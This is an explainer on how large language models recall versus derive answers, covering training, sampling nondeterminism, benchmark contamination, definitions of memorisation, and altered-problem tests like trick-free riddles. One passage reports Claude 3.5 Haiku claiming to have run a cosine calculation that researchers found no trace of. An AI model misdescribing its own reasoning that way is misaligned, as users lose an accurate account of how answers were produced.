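# Memorisation and reasoning in large language models, and why the same question can get different answers

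## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Asked for 17 × 24, a current model will almost always write 408. It may have stored the answer because the product appeared often in the text it learned from, or it may have carried out the multiplication. Recall is producing an answer from a stored association, and derivation is producing it by applying a procedure to the details of the question. Many answers probably involve some of both, and outsiders have trouble telling recall from derivation because of how these programs work and how developers train them.

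### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026), the token after "The cat sat on the" is "mat" with probability 0.41, "floor" with 0.19 and "sofa" with 0.11. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A model produces all its text this way, including dates of birth and algebra.

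The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the program uses to calculate output from input by multiplication and addition. Unless someone connects the model to a search engine or another tool, it uses only the weights and the prompt, and has no separate file of facts.

A model's weights get most of their content in pretraining. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this process as guessing, checking and updating. In the sentence "Mary had a little lamb", the model sees "Mary" and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training program compares these with the word that follows, "had", and adjusts the weights so that "had" becomes a little more probable. It then moves on to "Mary had", and so on through the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger,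 Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a corpus of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the model of the same name, whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI published all its training data.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *next token prediction* that this procedure teaches patterns in text and supplies no direct labels for what is correct. A wrong solution copied across many websites affects the weights just as a right one would. The corpus also contains many questions with their solutions, in textbooks, scientific papers and forum threads. A model can get better at predicting the last line of a textbook solution either by encoding that line in its weights or by encoding a way to work out lines of that kind, and the training procedure scores both the same.

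Developers also add such material on purpose. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens with a much higher share of mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, a stage they call midtraining. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, they had a model generate 100 similar problems and then write solutions to them. In a trial run on equal parts of this material and web text, the MATH score rose by 13.2 points. This is ordinary practice and did not involve copying the test. But when a test problem is of a familiar type, the training data now contains many like it, which makes it harder to say what a correct answer demonstrates.

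### Training on worked answers and on checked answers

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning addresses this with more training of the same kind, on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. For technical questions, the response often includes the steps that lead to the answer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning two open Swiss models on about 3.7 million text examples, a quarter of them mathematics and reasoning.

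To decide which questions needed written working, they had a preliminary version of the smaller model attempt each checkable question eight times without any working. If it got the answer right at least once, the question went into the training set with only its answer. If it failed all eight times, the question went in with a verified written solution. The preliminary model correctly answered only 11.9% of a 400,000-problem set from one mathematics collection at least once, compared with 99% of the instruction-following prompts. The finished models were therefore trained to answer some mathematics questions outright and others at length, depending on whether the earlier model could already answer them without working.

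The written solutions in that mixture came from other models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on roughly 800,000 samples from its large model R1, and the results beat its own attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning. A distilled model has seen a huge number of written derivations, but that doesn't establish how far it has learned the procedures rather than just their appearance.

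In reinforcement learning, the model tries a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. The checking program can be simple. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the model's code against test cases, and Xu and colleagues gave credit only for passing all of them.

The clearest demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI trained it directly from a base model, without first showing it worked examples. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working between the right markers. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training used these scores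 to adjust the model's weights. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the reward for markers, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A question contributes nothing if its attempts are all right or all wrong, because no attempt then differs from the average.

Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer and came to include checking, backtracking and trying other methods, none of which DeepSeek had asked for. This is decent evidence that training developed something useful in the written steps. But the reward depended on the answer, not the steps, so the model would have received the same reward for recalling an answer and adding plausible steps as for deriving it.

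### Written steps and silent ones

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought. This helps with long calculations because the model performs only a fixed number of calculation steps to produce each token, but every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

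In Apertus 1.5, the chain of thought can be turned on or off within a single model, and turning it on raises the smaller version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues found that training on written reasoning raised mathematics scores by seven to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the chains got stuck in repetition and never finished.

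A model that writes out no intermediate steps may still carry some out internally. It processes its input through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and later layers can use what earlier ones have computed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes straight away with "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated a group of internal features representing Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to push the output towards "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut active at the same time, consistent with a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

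The method gave its developers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. But other groups have reported similar results using other methods. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) collects studies in which early layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it to complete the inference.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5, the strongest, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, though the estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions test factual knowledge, so the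 three-minute figure does not measure derivation alone, but the results still show that an answer given without written reasoning was not necessarily recalled.

### Why one prompt can get two answers

After computing the probabilities, the software chooses a token, usually by drawing one at random in proportion to them. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the probabilities in the cat example are for a temperature of 1, "mat" is about 2.2 times as likely as "floor" at that temperature, 4.7 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.5 times as likely at 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

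Users cannot control the temperature of many reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own interface rejects a temperature setting for such models, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to the company's documentation.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, using the same prompt each time, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

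The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

Differences this small matter only when the choice between tokens was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect significant for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. But a long chain of thought includes many such close choices, and each step builds on the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change its accuracy. The choice between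 Queens and New York City as Feynman's birthplace was harmless because Queens is part of the city, but a different choice at the second step of a proof may not be.

Rewording a question changes the input, and therefore every probability, before any sampling or rounding occurs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effects of repeating and altering a prompt separately at temperature 0. For the small model gpt-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly and 0.57 when they altered it. For llama3.1-8b, the figures were 0.09 and 0.27. Both models are old, and the figures count different texts, which may well contain the same answer. Still, anyone who wants to know how rewording affects a model's answers must first find out how much those answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

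### Benchmarks and contamination

Most of the evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, where a program or another model can score the responses. Contamination occurs when those questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, which can happen without anyone being careless. Xu and colleagues, for example, had to drop the first problem of the 2026 AIME from one of their tests because it also appears in a training collection from 2025.

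Developers try to filter such material out, usually by searching for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. Xu and colleagues checked their fine-tuning examples against 595 benchmarks in this way. Ettinger and colleagues focused on midtraining, because earlier work suggested that memorisation is strongest near the end of training. But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a good deal of this material remained in Olmo 3's published data. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

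They also looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same task as a test question in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

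Those scores may not be all recall. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half with no duplicates. Stored answers could not have helped with the second half. The model seems to have learned some skill specific to MuSR, because its accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat. That comparison is weak, though, because Olmo 3 was near chance on the detective puzzles to begin with.

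Strong results don't show how a model reaches its answers either. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science writer John Pavlus was still puzzling over what these systems are doing, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. If a model answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24, the answer looks the same whether it came from memory or from multiplication. The difference matters when somebody asks for 17 × 26, or for the number of seats in 17 rows of 24. A procedure for multiplying should handle both, but a stored association may wrongly produce 408 for the first and nothing useful for the second. How often do models fail in this way, and is the way they reach the answer really the cause?

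## What counts as memorisation and what counts as reasoning

To count such failures, researchers need a definition of a memorised answer, and they use at least three. Two come mainly from work on privacy and copyright, where researchers worry that a model will reproduce somebody's text. The third comes from work on reasoning tests, where they worry that a model scores well only because the questions are familiar. An answer can be memorised under one definition but not another, so a result from one field may mean little in the other.

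### Three senses of memorisation

The simplest sense of memorisation is verbatim reproduction. A tester gives the model the first part of a passage from the training data and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the usual test uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token expected continuation. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a version called k-eidetic memorisation, which also requires that the passage appear in no more than k training examples.

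A model is unlikely to get 50 tokens in a row right by luck, so success usually means that it was trained on the text or something close to it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that the weights can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. The test also fits technical questions badly. A numerical answer may be only a token or two long, and *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contains it.

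A second sense concerns what would happen if one example had been missing from the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a training example x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = (accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate how much seeing a document in training raises accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A news report printed in capitals scored 0.65, so having seen it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. Two nearly identical reports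 on stock options scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't seen one of them had usually seen many similar documents. Common knowledge, such as Paris being a city in France, gets a low score for the same reason.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, use a third sense. A model has memorised a problem if it solves the original but fails on close variants that need the same principles, like a student who does well on practice problems without understanding the principles and then fails when a problem changes slightly. They measure this as the share of puzzles that a model solves at first but not consistently after small changes. Testers can apply this definition without seeing the training data, which makes it attractive for commercial models.

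### Where the three senses disagree

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) contrasted the first two senses in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

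Much of this happened because the training data still contained near-copies and shorter fragments of the passages. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. But some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable enough that a model can continue them correctly without having seen them.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but "John Doe" is a common placeholder that the model might produce after many other openings. They therefore divide the probability of the continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio suggests that the model associates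 the continuation with that particular opening. For the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the older test for memorisation did not meet the new one. The ratio is meant to approximate the result of retraining with less computation, but they compared it with retraining on only 50 passages and a 124-million-parameter model, finding a correlation of 0.71.

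For a technical question with a well-known answer, the removal sense gives a result that most people would find odd. If thousands of web pages print the answer, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, so the score is near zero even if the model only recalls the answer. Under the third sense, this model would count as memorising, because it would fail once someone altered the problem. The senses can also disagree in the other direction, since a model might recite a textbook proof word for word and still solve every variation on it, as a good mathematician can.

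The third sense is therefore the most useful one here, though it describes a symptom of memorisation. A model can also fail on a variant because the variant is harder or because the model makes an arithmetic mistake. Failure on a variant is more convincing evidence of memorisation when it is linked to familiarity with the original. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, greater memorisation of a riddle went with higher accuracy on that riddle and lower accuracy on an altered version.

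### Derivation as dependence on the relevant details

For practical purposes, a model derives an answer if the answer changes when, and only when, the relevant details of the question change. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this idea to separate memory from silent reasoning. The idea leads to two kinds of test. One is to reword the question while keeping the correct answer the same, in which case a derived answer should not change. The other is to make a small edit to the problem that changes the correct answer, and then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly, as a derived answer should.

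This definition does not require the model to show its working. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine, describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Most people use the word this way, but a model can copy the steps along with the conclusion, or compute something without writing the steps down. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues against using the word at all, because the standard definitions do not fit what these models compute. Dependence on details is a more modest property, and a tester can check for it without settling that argument.

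In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any definition based on behaviour. In the version given in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), a very large team of programmers has written a good reply to everything a judge might ask, and the machine looks up the replies. It would pass every test that used reworded questions and altered problems, even though it derives nothing. Most philosophers conclude that intelligence depends on the internal process as well as behaviour.

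A model that has memorised all 50 state capitals can also pass the behavioural test without reasoning, because its answer changes when the state changes, and only then. So the test works only if the altered problems are too numerous or too unusual for the training data to have covered them. Logic puzzles easily meet this condition. Xie and colleagues estimate that their eight-person format allows about 10²⁴ distinct puzzles. With smaller families of questions, passing the test is weaker evidence that the model derived its answers.

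### An illustration: the zeros at the end of 100!

The number 100!, pronounced "100 factorial", is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each zero at its end requires a factor of 10, which is 2 × 5. The product contains far more 2s than 5s, so the number of zeros equals the number of 5s. There are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100, and four of them (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second 5, so 100! ends in 24 zeros. This answer appears in many textbooks and on many websites.

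The table gives predictions for two idealised models, one that has only stored "24" and one that derives the answer. The predictions are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Version | Correct answer | Recall of "24" predicts | Derivation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many zeros does 100! end in? | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Reworded: what is the exponent of the largest power of 10 that divides 100!? | 24 | 24 if the new wording still triggers the association, otherwise a guess | 24 |
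| Altered: how many zeros does 137! end in? | 33 | 24, or a guess | 33 |
| Unfamiliar setting: how many zeros does 100! end in when written in base 12? | 48 | 24, or a guess | 48 |

The original question doesn't distinguish the two models, and the reworded one may not either. The altered problem is a better test, and a wrong answer to it can suggest how the model got there. For 137! there are 27 multiples of 5, five multiples of 25 and one multiple of 125, so it ends in 27 + 5 + 1 = 33 zeros. A model that answers 24 has probably recalled the famous answer for 100!. A model that answers 32 has probably copied the two-step method that suffices for 100! and missed the multiple of 125, which means it derived something, but by an incomplete method.

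Changing a number in a problem does not always change the answer. Both 100! and 104! end in 24 zeros, because there is no multiple of 5 from 101 to 104, so a model would give the same answer for 104! whether it recalled the answer for 100! or derived the new one. Testers who automate these changes have to compute each new answer and check that it differs from the original.

In base 12, each final zero stands for a factor of 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. The product 100! contains 97 factors of 2, enough for 48 pairs of 2s, and 48 factors of 3, so it ends in 48 zeros. Counting 5s no longer works, and a model can adapt the method only if it has stored or can work out why the method works. A correct answer might still be lucky, because counting only the factors of 3, the largest prime factor of 12, also gives 48. For 27! in base 12, that shortcut gives 13, but the right answer is 11.

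In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built tests on this principle by keeping the procedure and changing the conditions, such as by asking for sums in base 9. They added simple checks that the model had understood the new conditions, such as asking which number comes next in that base. Without such a check, a wrong answer might only mean that the model kept working in base 10. They also acknowledge that an unfamiliar base may be harder in itself, so a lower score does not prove that the model recalled its answers in base 10.

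### Cases that do not fit neatly

Calculations nearly always involve some recall. To work out 17 × 24, a person might use memorised times tables to get 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the results. The answer is derived, since it depends on both numbers in the right way, even though the pieces came from memory. The Dallas example from the previous section similarly has a step that joins two stored facts. We can ask about the route for a whole answer or for a single step, and the two can differ.

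Similarly, applying a remembered method to new numbers still counts as derivation. Hardly anyone who counts the zeros at the end of 137! invents the rule about multiples of 5. Problems arise when the model picks a method because the question resembles a famous one. In *League of LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a Dirichlet series, a type of infinite sum, and tried to turn it into a product over prime numbers. That works for the best-known example, the Riemann zeta function, but not for the series in the question. The researchers found similar mistakes in 22 of 280 responses and describe them as answering from memory. It might be more accurate to call them mixtures of memorisation and reasoning, because the choice of method ignored the details of the question but the working that followed may have used them.

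A recited solution can also look like a derivation. A model asked how many zeros 100! ends in may write "20 + 4 = 24" because it has seen that line many times. Altering the problem helps here too, since a model that writes 20 + 4 for 137! is reciting the solution for 100!.

Looking inside the model sometimes helps as well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, they found internal features representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the missing trace only suggests that Claude ran no calculation for the cosine.

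Models can also answer questions using rules of thumb, which are neither stored answers nor reliable procedures. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four models solve problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B they found internal units that each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more probable. Together, many such units make 158 the most probable answer. The researchers classified 91% of the most important units as rules of this type, and concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Anthropic found a related mechanism for 36 + 59, in which one pathway estimates the sum and another works out the last digit.

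Under the behavioural definition, a collection of rules like this counts as derivation only where its answers change correctly with the numbers. A short test can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model counts the zeros at the end of n! by dividing n by 4, rounding down and subtracting 1. This gives the correct answers for 100! (24) and 137! (33), but it gives 30 for 124! when the correct answer is 28. A correct answer to one altered problem can thus rule out a stored "24" without showing that the model has a sound method.

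### One spectrum or two processes

Researchers disagree about whether recall and derivation are two ends of a scale or two different things. The argument for a scale is that a model could store many different things about factorials, such as the number 24, the line "20 + 4 = 24", the two-step formula, the full rule of counting multiples of 5, 25, 125 and so on, or the reason that rule works. Each covers more questions than the last, and it is hard to say where memory ends and reasoning begins. Millière and Buckner argue along these lines that models can regurgitate their training data but can also blend patterns from it into something new, and they point to a philosophical tradition in which intelligence is built out of flexible copying.

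In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also describe reasoning and memorisation as two ends of a scale that measures how well a model generalises. Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by studying arithmetic in GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sums that were harder in base 10 also tended to be harder in other bases, which suggests a shared skill. But as the numbers got longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which Wu and colleagues read as a sign of memorisation in addition to that skill.

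The argument that memorisation and reasoning are two processes is based on how the computation runs. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search in which the next step and when to stop both depend on intermediate results. In the zeros problem, for example, one way to count the 5s is to divide by 5 repeatedly, rounding down, until the result is zero, and then add up the results. Starting from 100 gives 20 and 4. Starting from 137 gives 27, 5 and 1, which takes an extra step, and the only way to find out when to stop is to do the calculation. Looking up a stored answer doesn't depend on intermediate results in this way. The researchers argue that a model can carry out searches of unlimited length only if it writes its steps down.

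This standard is stricter than dependence on details because it excludes short silent calculations with a fixed number of steps. Nwadike and colleagues also need a category between memorisation and reasoning, which looks a little like a concession to the other side. They call it comprehension, and it covers associations that still hold after rewording but involve no search.

Block's machine, however, is a problem for the view that reasoning is only a matter of generality. A complete table of answers generalises perfectly and would sit at the far end of the scale, yet hardly anyone thinks that looking up answers in it is reasoning. So the way a system produces its answers must matter too. Graded test scores are compatible with both a single scale and two separate processes, since a model that mixes two processes in varying proportions will also produce graded scores. Experiments that edit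 a model's weights aim to provide better evidence by damaging one ability and checking whether the other survives.

### Facts, memorised text and contaminated tests

Factual recall, memorisation and contamination are different things, though people often treat them as the same complaint. Contamination is a property of the training data, memorisation is a property of the trained model (in one of the three senses above), and factual recall is a way of answering. There is often nothing wrong with factual recall. Nwadike and colleagues cite a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never met the term could not work it out from the question, so a model that recalls it has done what the question requires.

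Each can occur without the others. A test question may appear once in trillions of training tokens and leave no trace in the model, so contamination does not guarantee memorisation. If a model has memorised from a textbook that 100! ends in 24 zeros, and the test question is about 137!, it has memorised an answer without any contamination, and that memory may lead it to answer wrongly.

Nwadike and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of contamination. In the more severe kind, the training data contains the test items themselves. In the milder kind, it contains many problems of the same type. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by something like muscle memory. It is debatable whether the milder kind should count as cheating, since students also learn by practising.

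*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) shows how hard it is to prove memorisation from evidence of contamination. The researchers found that questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, are widely available online, but noted that this does not prove that any model memorised them. They then tested six models on reworded versions, expecting accuracy to fall if the models relied on familiar wording. GPT-4o's accuracy instead rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o had also written the new versions, which may have made them easier for it. Many MMLU questions ask for facts, and a model that knows a fact can recall it under almost any wording. A good score on reworded questions therefore doesn't rule out pure recall. To tell whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out, researchers need to change the problems in ways that also change the answers.

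## Evidence of recall from altered problems

Altering a problem can expose recall. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the next day. A model whose answer still mentions the horse's name has probably recalled the solution to the famous version.

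The argument behind altered-problem tests goes like this:

1. The model reliably solves the original problem.
2. The altered problem needs the same method and is no harder.
3. The model fails the altered problem, often by giving the original's answer.
4. So the model at least partly recalled its answer to the original.

The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, and each premise needs its own evidence. For the first premise, testers have to ask each question several times, because a model that is right half the time will often pass one version and fail the other by chance. The second premise needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as how well people do. The third matters because not all wrong answers suggest recall. A model that makes a slip in a new calculation may have derived its answer to the original too, but the horse's name is hard to explain without memory.

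### New names and numbers

In 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?* drew wide attention to the use of altered problems to test for recall. Wu and colleagues changed the rules of coding and chess tasks and the number base used for sums.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the new versions. The paper suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically, and people still cite it for that claim.

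The statistical evidence was weaker than the claim implied. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the statistics within weeks in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later reran the test on 20 of the models. The 50 versions of a question tend to be easy or hard together, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this by giving each question its own level of difficulty, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

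They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, which is a problem for the second premise, and this difference in number size accounted for the significant result in four of the eight remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, which included rewording the worked examples in the prompt and asking for code.

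None of this shows that the drop was zero, because a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a fall of a few points. But a small fall that depends on the size of the numbers and the layout of the prompt is poor evidence that models were recalling answers. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem with changing numbers: a failure could come from the arithmetic or from the reasoning.

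### Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles avoid most of these difficulties, since removing the trick should make a question easier. Researchers at Princeton collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle*, published in June 2026, and changed a few words in each so that the obvious answer became correct. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg stays in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take eggs.

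The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. Another model marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. Some questions had more than one reasonable answer, so for the main results the researchers accepted any answer that logically works. They also gave 100 adults six questions each, three of each kind, to answer on paper with no time limit.

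Models scored 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on versions altered to remove the trick, while people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though the size of the drop varied widely.

| | Riddles completed almost word for word | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
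| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human scores are the best support for the second premise in any of these studies. People found the altered questions much easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' failures. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models often had something to recall, while the researchers excluded the eight responses from people who already knew the riddle.

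To measure what the models had memorised, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation by how much of the original text it reproduced in order. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, but there were some riddles that none of them could complete. Models that completed more riddles also solved more of them.

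The researchers then compared these scores with accuracy on individual riddles, allowing for some models being better and some riddles being easier. When a model's recall of a riddle's text was one standard deviation higher, its odds of success were 1.43 times as high on that riddle and 0.76 times as high on the altered twin. For a question that a model would otherwise get right half the time, that means about 59% for the original and 43% for the twin.

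This comes close to showing recall, because knowing a particular riddle was associated with failing its altered version. But the change from 50% to 43% is small compared with the average gap of 34 points between real and altered riddles. Some of the remaining gap may come from a more general habit of looking for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle. The researchers found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles used some trick or non-literal reading, but they didn't count how many repeated the original's answer. A model that invents a new pun has not recalled an answer, even if it has learned from many riddles that the answer is usually a pun.

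Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles almost word for word, and Gemini still scored 86% on versions with the trick removed. So a model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Memorising the text makes recall possible, but whether the model relies on recall depends on something else.

The models answered with extended reasoning switched off, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. This left them almost no room to write down a first idea, check it against the wording and revise it. The study is therefore good evidence about what models do when they answer quickly, but it does not show whether they would make the same mistakes after a long chain of thought.

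### Taking away the right option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice exam question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. They argued that a model could no longer succeed by associating the question with familiar words and would have to rule out every other option.

They tried this on 16 models with two sets of questions, MMLU (the public exam mentioned earlier) and a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions that nobody had put online. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of the original score on MMLU and 50% on the private set. On the English version of MMLU, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 66% to 9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 89% to 65%.

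These are dramatic numbers, but I would be wrong to count them all as recall.

 

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in exams, and models may have learned to avoid it. Contamination also doesn't easily explain the results on the private set, because models that had mainly been recalling leaked test answers should have lost much less accuracy on questions they had never seen. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same researchers interpret the gap between the two sets as a sign of partial contamination, and report that accuracy fell much less for models trained for reasoning than for the others.

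The test can't check the third premise, because the answer to the original question is no longer among the options. It also doesn't fully block recall. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the other answers". A model that recalls Canberra can choose correctly because Canberra isn't listed. A model that fails may be able to recall the fact but be bad at rejecting plausible alternatives. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes a similar explanation, that models choose the option that seems least wrong.

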